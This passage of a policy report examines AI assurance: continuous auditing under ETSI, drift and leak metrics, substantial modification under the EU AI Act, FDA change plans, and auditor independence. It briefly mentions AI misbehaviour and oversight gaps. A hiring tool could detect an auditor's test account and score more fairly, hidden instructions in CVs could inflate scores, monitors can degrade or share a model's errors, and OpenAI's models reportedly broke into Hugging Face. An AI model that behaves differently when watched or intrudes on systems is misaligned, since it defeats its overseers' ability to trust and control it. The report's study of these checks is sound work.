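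The scanner can also miss leaks. If all 300 detections were real and the scanner caught only half of the leaks, the true rate would be 0.6%, and the assistant should have failed. ETSI requires providers to identify sources of uncertainty in their measurements, including any from AI in the testing tools. The example's record gives no miss rate for the scanner, so a reader can't tell how reliable the pass is.

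A monthly average can also hide a bad week. The company scans weekly but reports one figure for the month. Three weeks at 0.1% and one at 0.9% would give the same 0.3% average if all four were equally busy. An assurer should ask for the weekly figures, especially after an update.

### A drift index that fails

ETSI's other invented company forecasts sales of thousands of products for an online retailer. If shoppers' habits change, the forecasts may become less accurate and the retailer will order too much or too little stock. Every day, the company checks whether recent data still resemble the data it used to train the model.

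It uses the population stability index (PSI), a common measure of drift. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the data into bands and compares each band's share of the total at two different times:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bands. Suppose the CV tool's provider tracks applicants' years of experience:

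| Experience | Share in January | Share in June | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 50% | 30% | 0.102 |
| 5 to 15 years | 30% | 32% | 0.001 |
| Over 15 years | 20% | 38% | 0.116 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.219 |

For applicants with under five years' experience, the calculation is (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.50), or −0.20 × −0.511, which gives 0.102. No band's contribution can be negative, so growth in one band never cancels a decline in another. If the two patterns were identical, the index would be zero.

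ETSI cites a rule of thumb that treats an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as moderate drift and anything higher as major drift. The forecasting company set its limit at 0.20. In the first week of August 2025 it recorded an index of 0.27, after three consecutive days above the limit. Its status changed to "non-conformant (temporary)", and it had until 15 August to retrain the model on recent data and update how it normalises the inputs. The example leaves open whether the retailer should keep relying on the forecasts until then.

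With the same limit of 0.20, the CV tool would fail at 0.219. But the provider chooses the bands, and if it had put everyone with at least five years' experience into one band, that band would have grown from 50% to 70%, the index would have been 0.169, and the tool would have passed. Very experienced applicants are likely to be older, so their growing number is a reason to check for age discrimination, but the wider band would hide that growth.

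Passing after a repair can be misleading too. The forecasting company compares new data with its training data, so retraining the model on recent data also changes the baseline. The index should then fall even if the forecasts are no better. The method checks a repair by repeating the same measurements, so the company could clear the failure without fixing the problem. The company should also compare its forecasts with actual sales, which it can do a week later.

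### What the cycle can miss

Traditional audits typically take place every six to twelve months, and the continuous method eliminates the gaps between them, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute that helped write the specification. At best, this is true only of the things a provider measures, and the provider has a lot of control over what those are.

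The provider drafts the metrics and supplies the evidence even when an outsider judges the result. *Towards a Risk-Based Continuous Auditing-Based Certification for Machine Learning* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2023) describes an earlier version of the method, in which the auditor compares the evidence with the thresholds, and warns that a company could alter evidence gathered on its own premises. Under ETSI's specification, the provider oversees the software that makes the comparison and writes the report, so an outside auditor who reads only the results is largely trusting the provider. The auditor can still examine the underlying evidence, but that evidence needs to be protected from tampering.

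A provider can get a flattering report without falsifying anything, because the specification lets it accept a risk instead of reducing it, and an accepted risk drops out of the assessment. The CV company could accept the risk that its tool marks down people with career breaks, and the report would contain no measurement of it. ETSI does require providers to cover unwanted bias in some form and to name a person with authority to accept risks. An auditor could object to the omission on the third-party path, but no outsider has to review the decision on the self-assessment path.

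Honest providers still have to make value judgements when they choose metrics and thresholds. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. If 200 people in 100,000 had melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate, but would miss all 200 patients. A company that judges its app by accuracy alone treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad.

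The right threshold also depends on what the app is for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an app that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, but a less accurate one might be good enough to supplement visits to a general practitioner. They expect harmonised standards to prescribe procedures and leave such choices largely to providers.

ETSI requires a provider to justify its thresholds by the product's intended use and setting. In the support-ticket example, though, the engineers decided what leak rate was acceptable, and nothing suggests they asked the customers whose phone numbers might leak. An assurer can't remove this value judgement, but it can publish the threshold, the reasons for it, and how many people a product could harm and still pass.

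In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a conference talk, Knoblauch (2023) acknowledged that the method isn't fully automated, that choosing metrics can be subjective, and that some aspects of quality can't be measured. The human oversight required by the AI Act is an example of something that can't be measured. Software can record how long a recruiter keeps a CV open, but not whether the recruiter thinks about it. If the provider measured oversight by the share of rejected CVs that recruiters opened, recruiters could reach 100% by clicking through the list. It would be better to mark oversight as something the software can't assess and have a person test it at scheduled reviews.

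The stability index has a more specific limitation, which is that ETSI's example applies it only to the model's input data, so it can't detect a change in how the model treats those data. Suppose the supplier updates the CV tool while the mix of applicants stays the same. The tool used to shortlist 30% of both men and women, but now shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. The impact ratio falls from 1 to 0.67, while the index stays at zero.

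The provider could catch this by also tracking shortlisting rates. But those rates would not change either if the retailer stopped having recruiters review rejected applications. More qualified people would lose their chance of an interview, while every measurement of the software looked normal. To detect the change, the provider would need information from the retailer about how its recruiters work.

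A high index does not prove that a product has got worse, so it is a better reason to investigate than to revoke a certificate.

### Who checks the monitor

Brown, the auditor who wants an independent professional to evaluate the monitoring system, bases his case on what he calls the bootstrapping problem. Nobody can establish that an AI system is reliable by checking it against itself or against another unverified system. For example, if a company uses one language model to judge whether another's answers are safe, it still has to find out whether the first model judges accurately.

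Brown's solution has three layers: the product, which changes all the time, automated monitoring of the product, and a periodic review by an independent professional. The reviewer decides whether the metrics measure what they are supposed to, whether the thresholds are defensible, and whether the organisation has the skills to run the monitoring. Brown expects a review to take weeks and to be needed much less often than the measurements.

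ETSI's specification supports Brown on the need for an initial review, but gives less support for requiring the reviewer to be independent. The stakeholders who approve the set-up can be any people or organisations with an interest in the system, which could include the provider's own managers. An auditor on the third-party path must be independent, but only has to "verify or formally accept" the provider's scope and metrics, so the auditor could accept a scanner without testing it. Brown takes the clause to mean that the auditor assumes responsibility for the set-up, which a good auditor would do, but the wording does not require it.

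Brown also wants the review repeated at regular intervals as well as after major changes. The specification requires the provider to maintain a procedure for reviewing and updating the set-up, with feedback from the auditor, but it sets no interval, so Brown is mistaken in writing that it contemplates regular reviews.

Brown is right that the specification should go further, because a monitor can get worse without anyone changing it. Suppose customers start writing their phone numbers in a format that the support-ticket scanner doesn't recognise. The measured leak rate would fall while the real one rose, and nobody would investigate because the figures would seem to be improving. A yearly test of the scanner would have a good chance of finding the fault.

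An auditor's tools may themselves need auditing, and so on without end. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* mentions this possible "infinite regress". In practice, the chain of checks can be short. For example, someone could run 200 tickets containing known personal data through the scanner and count how many it flags. A person can check that count by hand, so no other AI system is needed to verify it.

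Hiring a professional doesn't ensure that anyone will run such a test. The UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, reviewed the country's six largest audit firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality, and five had no indicators for it, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). A law that required an independent review of the monitor should therefore specify some of what the review must include, such as a test with planted faults and a published miss rate.

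### Trials so far

There have been few trials, and the best documented one, described by Knoblauch and Großmann, was in cloud security rather than AI. It involved two services that banks could use to exchange sensitive personal data with regulators. Software collected evidence from both services and assessed it against a selection of security requirements. A certifying body received the results and issued a certificate. The pilot showed that the technical parts could work together and that a certifier could act on automated evidence, but checking whether a hiring tool is fair is much harder than checking whether encryption is switched on.

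In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) built a proof of concept around a system that answers questions about medical images. The system was trained on radiology images, and they assessed it against part of a questionnaire that notified bodies had written for AI in medical devices. Their abstract presents the work as an illustration of how to evaluate conformity and reports no figures for problems caught or missed. A prototype like this can show that engineers can turn part of a questionnaire into automated checks, but it would take a hospital trial to show that the checks protect patients.

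The prototype also offers little evidence about compliance with the AI Act. When Team-NB (2024), an association of notified bodies, published a version of the questionnaire, it explained that the questionnaire was based on medical device law and did not yet take the Act's specific requirements into account. The trial was also not independent of the method's designers. Knoblauch works at Fraunhofer FOKUS, whose *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act* says that FOKUS played a key role in the specification.

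*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) tests a related approach on a credit-scoring model and a medical imaging system. It adapts a cyber security format so that software can record compliance evidence while a model is training. This could keep auditors from receiving evidence that is already six months old, though newer evidence doesn't fix a badly chosen metric.

A more convincing trial would run ETSI's method alongside yearly audits of the same products. Independent researchers could plant faults, then compare how many each method found, how quickly it found them and how many false alarms it raised.

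## Which changes call for a fresh assessment

ETSI's method repeats a provider's measurements after every new release, but it doesn't specify when a change is big enough to require a new assessment. Suppose the maker of the CV tool edits its scoring instructions twice a week, and an outside assessment takes three weeks, about as long as many of the tests in Singapore's pilot. If every edit needed an assessment, the company would need about 100 a year but have time for only 17, so it would have to give up most of its edits. But without any reassessment, the certificate could soon describe a version of the tool that no employer still uses.

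### The EU AI Act's test

The EU addresses this problem with the concept of a substantial modification. Article 3(23) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For the CV tool, the provider only has to repeat internal control and sign a new declaration, without an outside assessor.

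A provider can change a system's intended purpose without changing its code. The Act defines intended purpose to include the context and conditions of use, as described in sales materials as well as technical documents. A brochure that recommended the CV tool for choosing whom to promote could therefore change the tool's intended purpose.

CERRE illustrates the test with a retailer that buys a similar hiring tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer then uses the tool to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds in their attendance records and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes probably amount to a substantial modification. It is less clear whether the same would be true if the retailer used the tool for all its vacancies, retrained it on the past year's applications or lowered the cut-off score through the vendor's own settings screen, or if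 the vendor installed a newer underlying model. The answer depends heavily on what the original assessment covered.

Article 43(4) exempts planned changes to systems that keep learning after sale, if the provider fixed the changes in advance and documented them. The definition has a similar effect for other systems, because it excludes anything the provider foresaw or planned. This is sensible, but it rewards providers for planning as broadly as they can. For example, the CV company might write that it "may replace the model from time to time". That shouldn't be enough, because Annex IV requires a detailed description of planned changes. But under internal control, no outsider checks the description before sale.

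It is also unclear when a change "affects" compliance. Recital 128 uses the looser "may affect" and gives a new operating system as an example, which could cover much routine maintenance. The Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, is more lenient. As CERRE explains, under the guide software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and manufacturers don't have to repeat tests of anything a substantial modification didn't affect. A new conformity assessment can therefore reuse much of the old evidence.

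Official guidance has not yet resolved these questions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk, and in June the AI Office was still working on guidelines about modifications. The Commission has explained the same term for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, in guidance with 67 practical examples (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). According to CERRE, the question in the draft of that guidance was whether an update creates new ways to attack a product or makes a known risk more likely or more serious. The AI Office could use this approach, but it would still have to decide how far a hiring tool's shortlisting rates can move before the tool needs a fresh assessment.

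For now, providers have to judge whether a change affects compliance with requirements that mostly lack agreed tests. Harmonised standards might eventually help, but by October 2026 only the one on quality management had come out, according to the European Parliament's research service.

Whether a change counts as a substantial modification also matters to a company whose older product is exempt under Article 111. The exemption ends when the product's design changes significantly, which Recital 177 equates in substance with a substantial modification. A provider that admitted to such a modification would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements for the first time.

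### When an updated system is still the same system

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) treats the test as the philosophical question of when a changing object remains the same object. The paper describes a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds fairness constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and explanations of what differences in a patient's details would change the result. Meanwhile, the hospital's engineers make their own changes.

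The system's accuracy stays stable, but clinicians find that its explanations have become useless. The provider insists that this is still the system it certified, while many clinicians want a full reassessment. Stable accuracy alone doesn't show that the system still complies with the AI Act, which also has requirements on transparency and human oversight. But the Act doesn't specify how bad the explanations must get before they affect compliance.

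Ferrario argues that a system stays the same only if it keeps the same function, the same commitments that define proper working (such as accuracy and fairness), and the same overall level of success in meeting them. The new fairness constraints and explanations change the commitments, so the triage system is a new one unless the provider planned for them. This approach is useful for organising the argument because the provider has to write down commitments other than accuracy.

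Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict. A repair that made the system more accurate would change how well it met its commitments and so turn it into a new system. The overall level also combines many commitments into a single score, so better accuracy could hide worse explanations. An assessor would do better to set a separate minimum for each commitment and allow improvements. Ferrario presents the framework as a conceptual aid and has not tested it as a compliance procedure.

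Ferrario also considers copies of a system in use at the same time. The triage provider has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If one institution finds a fault, all twelve copies might have it, or that institution's own engineers might have introduced it. A regulator has to decide whether a correction at one institution should apply to the others, but Ferrario finds no test in the Act for when two copies count as the same system.

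A change to one product can also affect another that nobody has modified. CERRE describes a hospital where one product scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. The scoring product's provider recalibrates it under a plan made in advance, and its accuracy for elderly patients improves. But the ward alarm now receives scores it was never tested on, and may perform worse. Neither product has clearly undergone a substantial modification. Only the hospital can see both products, so it should test the alarm again whenever the scoring product changes.

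### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, the FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices agree some future changes with it before making them. Normally, a manufacturer has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan, which removes that step for the changes it covers. The FDA's final guidance on these plans for AI, published in December 2024, sets out how they work:

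1. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it expects to make, such as retraining the model to reduce false alarms or supporting another make of scanner. It also states whether all users will get the same update.
2. For each change, it writes a protocol that covers the data, the retraining method, the tests the new version must pass, and how it will install the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.
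4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of its review of the device.
5. The manufacturer later makes a change and runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without returning to the FDA, but must keep records. If it fails, the plan does not permit its release.

Changes made under an agreed plan must keep the device within its intended use. In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA gave the hypothetical example of software that warns intensive care staff when a patient becomes unstable. Under such a plan, the manufacturer could retrain the software to give fewer false alarms. But it would need a new review to claim that the software could predict instability 15 minutes ahead.

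The FDA accepted such a plan before Congress passed the law. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Health's software, which uses AI to guide people taking ultrasound images of the heart. The agency's 2021 action plan for AI software drew attention to the change control plan that came with the product. The FDA has since accepted plans from other manufacturers. It asks manufacturers to describe the plan in the device's public documents, but they generally keep the records of each update themselves. Outsiders can therefore learn that a plan exists much more easily than how often the company has used it or whether patients benefited.

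These plans are much stricter than the AI Act's exemption for a product such as the CV tool, because a public agency examines the planned changes and the tests. But this independent review happens at the start. When the new version is ready, the manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the version has passed.

An assurer could adapt this for the CV tool by keeping a set of test CVs that the provider has never seen. The plan might let the provider move to its supplier's next model version if the impact ratio stays at 0.90 or more and the share of qualified applicants the tool misses rises by no more than one percentage point. The plan would also have to limit how many times the provider can attempt the test. An unfair version with a 5% chance of passing by luck would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

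The FDA's approach fits less well when another company controls the model. A manufacturer that trains its own model can describe the next version and keep the old one if the update fails. The CV company may know little about the next version, and its supplier may retire the old one on a fixed date. The CV company's plan therefore needs a fallback, such as having recruiters read every CV until a replacement passes.

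### Findings that lapse

Under the EU's rules, an assessment generally stands until someone decides that a change was substantial. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that findings lapse when their stated conditions fail. A finding could then lapse automatically even if nobody had shown that the product got worse.

An assurance report on the CV tool might contain these findings. The intervals follow the general scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose.

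| Finding | What must stay true | When someone checks |
|---|---|---|
| The provider investigates complaints properly | Same procedure, with enough trained staff | Once or twice a year |
| The tool shortlists women and men at similar rates | Same model version and scoring instructions, or changes within an agreed plan | At each release, with automatic daily checks of the configuration |
| Hidden instructions in CVs don't raise an applicant's score | Same model and filters, and no successful new attack | At each release and after any incident |
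| Recruiters catch most wrongful rejections | Recruiters still read every rejected CV | Twice a year, using employers' records |

When each finding has its own conditions, a change requires reassessing only the findings it affects. If the provider rewrote the scoring instructions outside the agreed plan, the finding about shortlisting rates would lapse, but the finding about complaints would remain valid.

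It is hard to decide how narrowly to write the conditions for a finding to remain valid. If any edit to the instructions ended a finding, findings would lapse every week and employers would learn to ignore the notices. Requiring the model to remain "substantially the same" would leave the parties arguing again about what counts as substantial. An advance plan solves much of this, because a finding can remain valid after any change that stays within the plan and passes its tests. The assurer also needs to publish the current status of each finding so that an employer that saved the report in January can learn that part of it lapsed in March.

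### Six changes to the CV tool

Suppose an independent assurer has approved the CV tool for ranking retail applicants in Ireland, with recruiters reading every rejected CV. The assurer's report includes a plan for minor edits. The table gives a reasonable default for each of six later changes. A targeted reassessment repeats the tests that a change could affect, while a full reassessment examines the whole product again.

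| Change | Response | Main reason | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider edits the prompt to get shorter explanations | No action by the assurer, if the agreed tests pass | The scoring criteria stay the same | Provider |
| The provider adds a filter that removes hidden text from CVs | Targeted reassessment | The filter might also remove genuine text | Provider |
| The supplier silently updates the model | Targeted reassessment, and a full one if results cross the agreed limits | The tested version is no longer in use, but the difference may be small | Supplier, and the provider if it monitors for changes |
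| The provider swaps to another company's model | Full reassessment | Accuracy, bias and security may all change | Provider, and employers if it tells them |
| The provider starts selling the tool in Poland | Targeted reassessment | The language, qualifications and applicants differ | Provider's sales staff |
| The tool gains the power to reject candidates | Full reassessment | Recruiters no longer check its mistakes | Provider if it builds the feature, otherwise perhaps only the employer |

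Some prompt edits need a targeted reassessment. For example, an instruction to favour candidates with unbroken employment changes who gets shortlisted. The provider needs to test even a request for shorter explanations, because an instruction to write less was one of the changes that made Claude Code worse.

Small edits can also add up. If each of 20 edits lowered the impact ratio by 0.01, the ratio would fall from 0.95 to 0.75, even though no single edit looked important. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the substantial modification test, but suggests that the AI Office consider periodic checks of their combined effect. A provider can catch much of this decline sooner by comparing each new version with the one the assurer tested instead of the previous one.

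The new filter is meant to make the tool safer, but it could harm some applicants. For example, it might delete text from CVs with unusual layouts, including some made with software for blind people. The assurer should run CVs in many formats through the tool with the filter on and off, and compare the scores. The assurer has no reason to recheck the provider's complaints procedure.

A silent update is the hardest of the six to notice. The provider could score the same 200 CVs every night and look for a shift larger than the tool's normal variation. It shouldn't count on a warning, because the AI Act largely doesn't specify how companies should notify one another of modifications, as CERRE points out, but a contract could require advance notice. If the supplier won't explain a change, the assurer should test more widely, because it has less reason to assume the change was small.

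A provider that replaces its model at least knows the date and can arrange the reassessment beforehand. It should be careful about first trying the new model on a tenth of real applicants. CERRE notes that the law is unclear on whether such a trial counts as development or as deployment of a modified system. Either way, an applicant could miss out on an interview because of a mistake in the trial.

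The move to Poland involves no new code, but Epic's sepsis model showed that a product can perform much worse in a new setting. The assurer would need Polish CVs, people who understand Polish qualifications, and advice on Polish employment law. If the provider's documents limited the tool to Ireland, the move might also change the tool's intended purpose and legally require a new conformity assessment. The provider could still reuse its security tests, so the legal category doesn't determine how much work is necessary.

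Letting the tool reject candidates by itself increases harm the most, even if its scores stay the same. Suppose the tool wrongly gives low scores to 600 of a retailer's 60,000 applicants each year, and recruiters used to correct half of those errors. Once the tool rejects people without review, the number wrongly rejected doubles from 300 to 600. EU data protection law also restricts significant decisions that software makes alone.

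The retailer could create this power itself by linking the tool's scores to software that sends rejection emails. If that amounted to a substantial modification, Article 25 would make the retailer the provider of the modified system. CERRE finds no direct duty to tell the original provider, however. The original provider might still notice through its link to the retailer's applicant database, where rejections would start to appear seconds after the scores. An assurer that relies on recruiters to catch mistakes should ask to see the times of the scores and rejections.

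## Who may act as assurer and what access they need

An assurer comparing the times of the CV tool's scores and rejections must have access to the retailer's records, the skill to interpret them, and no incentive to overlook what they show. Employers who read the assurer's report can't easily check whether the assurer meets these requirements, so someone else has to.

In *Schellman CEO*, an article about the White House accord, Desai (2026) asks, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. The question is still fair, because in most places anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes the field as fragmented and its work as largely ad hoc.

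### Four levels of assurance

How much an assurer can conclude depends largely on what it can see and for how long. Brundage and colleagues divide audits of the companies that build the most capable models into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Black-box access lets an auditor send requests to a model and read its answers. Grey-box access also lets the auditor see some of the model's internal workings and records, and white-box access gives the auditor full access to the model.

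| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect | What it can miss | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some hostile testing | Glaring gaps between policy and documents; dangers that standard tests reveal | Any deliberate concealment | Already |
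| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box; samples of logs; records of decisions and incidents | Repeating the company's own tests, interviewing staff, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Sophisticated fraud, secret training runs | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models; any process or member of staff | Continuous monitoring, reviewing big decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion, sabotaged monitoring equipment | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
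| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware and buildings | Unannounced inspections, hardware checks, several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Completely new ways to cheat | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies.

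The full scale is more than the CV company needs, since it has no data centres to inspect, but the difference between the lower two levels still matters. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests, and a dishonest provider could similarly recognise the assurer's test account and give it fairer scores than real employers get. An assurer with only black-box access would probably miss this, but one that could also read the logs from real employers and rerun some of their CVs would have a good chance of finding it.

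Progress up the scale since January is hard to measure. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. METR has since investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that important AI companies have also committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Six have promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of the month. But a company could keep this promise with a three-week engagement or a three-year one, so the promises are weak evidence of the level of assurance.

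### Who chooses and pays

The CV company would normally choose and pay its assurer. Most schemes forbid a fee that depends on the result, but the assurer still knows that a harsh report could lose it next year's contract. The company could also describe the tool to three assurers, ask each how it would test for bias, and hire the one with the easiest test. Employers would see one favourable report and would not know that the company had approached two other firms.

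Standard contracts would give providers less reason to shop for a lenient assurer, because every assurer would have the same minimum access and the same duty to report. Disclosure would also help. American listed companies must announce a change of auditor and any recent disagreements with the old one. Under a similar rule for AI, employers would learn if a provider had dismissed two assurers in a year.

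An assurer with many clients depends less on any one of them. Accountants often treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. Brundage and colleagues suspect that auditors of frontier AI may need a higher limit, since there are so few companies to audit. A higher limit may be realistic, but it would let auditors depend more on a single client in the part of the industry where a lenient audit could do the most harm.

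Assurers can depend on a company for computing power as well as fees. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge for their models, and Stan reports that it ran on credits OpenAI paid for. OpenAI's payment doesn't show that METR went easy on it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power for their tests, and few non-profits could pay such a large bill themselves. But a company that supplies the credits could make the next investigation smaller by supplying fewer.

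Some organisations avoid the problem by needing little from developers. According to a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, the research group Redwood could survive losing its official relationships with developers. This works for research that doesn't need company records, but an assurer that has to examine a provider's logs every month can't risk losing the relationship unless the law or a contract guarantees its access.

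Consulting creates a different conflict, because an assurer that helped design the CV tool's bias tests would later be judging its own work. The EU's Digital Services Act bars an audit firm from selling related services to a platform for 12 months before and after the audit. Brundage and colleagues also want lead auditors to hold no shares directly in the company. Other team members would only have to disclose theirs, because so many experts own shares in AI companies. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks, as long as somebody else leads the audit.

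Continuous assurance lengthens the relationship between assurer and provider. By its third year, an assurer knows the CV tool well enough to notice small changes, but it also knows the engineers personally, relies on the income, and has earlier conclusions to defend. If it approved a poor threshold in the first year, correcting that threshold would require it to admit its own mistake.

Rotating assurers limits this problem but loses some experience. The Digital Services Act allows no more than ten consecutive years with one audit firm, and US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. Ten years is longer than most AI products have existed. A provider could keep its main assurer for a few years while a different firm repeated a sample of the tests each year. This would preserve most of the experience and give the other firm a reason to find the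 main assurer's mistakes.

### Pooled fees, assigned auditors and a supervisor

Disclosure and rotation still let the company choose its own assurer. The best evidence for taking that choice away comes from a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013). Some factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors as usual. The researchers randomly assigned auditors to the others, paid them from a central pool and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors chosen by factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. The assigned auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less.

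This is strong evidence that a good auditor can behave badly under bad incentives. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the same plants got all of them. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a language model, because two honest assurers could disagree about how much bias is acceptable in a model.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in and assign an auditor to each audit. Companies could then no longer shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors would no longer have to please a company to get their next job.

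Voluntary membership is the weak point, because a developer that feared a strict auditor could stay out unless customers or the law required it to join. The proposal argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, yet it would have a clearinghouse under direct government oversight assign auditors. A politically controlled clearinghouse could send the toughest auditors to companies the government disliked. Random assignment among qualified firms would reduce that danger, though assuring medical software would still take different skills from assuring hiring tools.

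Brundage and colleagues would add a supervisor modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the accounting scandal at Enron. This non-profit would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of bad auditors, and the government would approve its standards. It could check an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and seeing whether it reached the same conclusion. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from taking control.

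A supervisor could also check that assurers are competent, which better pay arrangements can't ensure. Someone assessing the CV tool has to understand statistics, employment law and attacks on language models, and few people know all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor should hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also want a basic qualification for auditors, with additional ones for subjects such as biosecurity. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on the same problem for evaluators of those models. A practical exam might score candidates on how many planted faults they find in a product.

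A government can combine these remedies because they address different failures. Assignment and pooled fees reduce the reward for leniency, and a supervisor can catch auditors who are lenient or incompetent anyway. A supervisor is easier to add to an existing market because companies can keep hiring their own auditors. But it needs expert staff, who would come from the same small pool as the auditors.

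### Grading the party, the substrate and the evidence

An assurer without financial ties can still lack independence in practice. Suppose the CV tool marks down people with career breaks, and an outside assurer uses the same underlying model to judge whether the rejections were reasonable. The assurer's check may well repeat the mistake and rate those rejections as reasonable.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, from September 2026, proposes a protocol that separately grades the independence of the assessing party, the evidence and the "substrate" (the model, tools and other technical components that the auditor's AI may share with the product). The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

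| Grade | Assessing party | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The product or its operators | Same model version, instructions and tools | The product's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Different model version, some shared tools or hosting | Ordinary logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | An outside firm that the company hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes are detectable |
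| 3 | An assessor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component in the checks that matter | Records from protected hardware, so that fabrication is detectable too |

The protocol is meant for AI agents that act with little supervision, so it suits a CV tool that rejects applicants by itself better than one that only ranks them. An outside firm paid by the provider would get a 2 for the assessing party. If the firm judged rejections with the same model the tool uses, it would get a 0 for substrate and therefore a 0 overall. It could fix this cheaply by having people review a sample of the rejections and using a simple script to count the women and men rejected. Its overall grade would then be 1, because it would still rely on the provider's ordinary logs.

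Hiring more AI judges helps less than it seems to if they make the same mistakes. The paper uses a formula from survey sampling:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ measures how strongly their errors are correlated, from 0 to 1. The paper cites a test in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges. This implies that ρ was about 0.44, in which case even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.3 independent ones. The judges in the test evaluated text rather than performing audits, so the figure is only a rough guide.

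The paper also estimates what share of an AI product's missed faults different auditors would find and report. An internal team using a second AI from the same model family would report 5.9% of the faults visible in ordinary logs. An outside firm using the same family, with tamper-evident records, would report only slightly more in its worst case, 8.9%. An internal team with different technology and the best evidence would report 51.6%.

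The paper's results depend on numbers that were chosen, not measured, including the assumption that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds. If the team reported only 10%, its result would fall from 51.6% to about 8.6%, slightly below the outside firm's. People disagree about how often employees report bad news to a company that wants to sell its product, so these results don't show that companies can audit themselves if they buy a different model.

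The grades can also mislead a regulator. The paper suggests a minimum of 2 in every column for high-risk products, though it treats its minimums as placeholders. The internal team with different technology fails this minimum, even though the model predicts that it would outperform an auditor who just met it. The paper also gives notified bodies a 3 for the assessing party, but in the EU the provider normally chooses and pays them, which fits the description of a 2.

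Evidence that nobody has altered can still be incomplete. The paper describes a register of 3,413 web addresses in which 82 readings may have been partial, including 74 that stopped exactly at the measuring tool's size limit. A digital signature would have proved only that nobody had altered those readings. An assurer who gets a secure log of the CV tool's decisions still has to ask whether it includes every applicant.

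The separate grades are more useful than the overall one. An employer that reads "2, 0, 1" learns that the assurer came from outside, relied on the same AI as the product and trusted the provider's logs.

### California's rules for auditors

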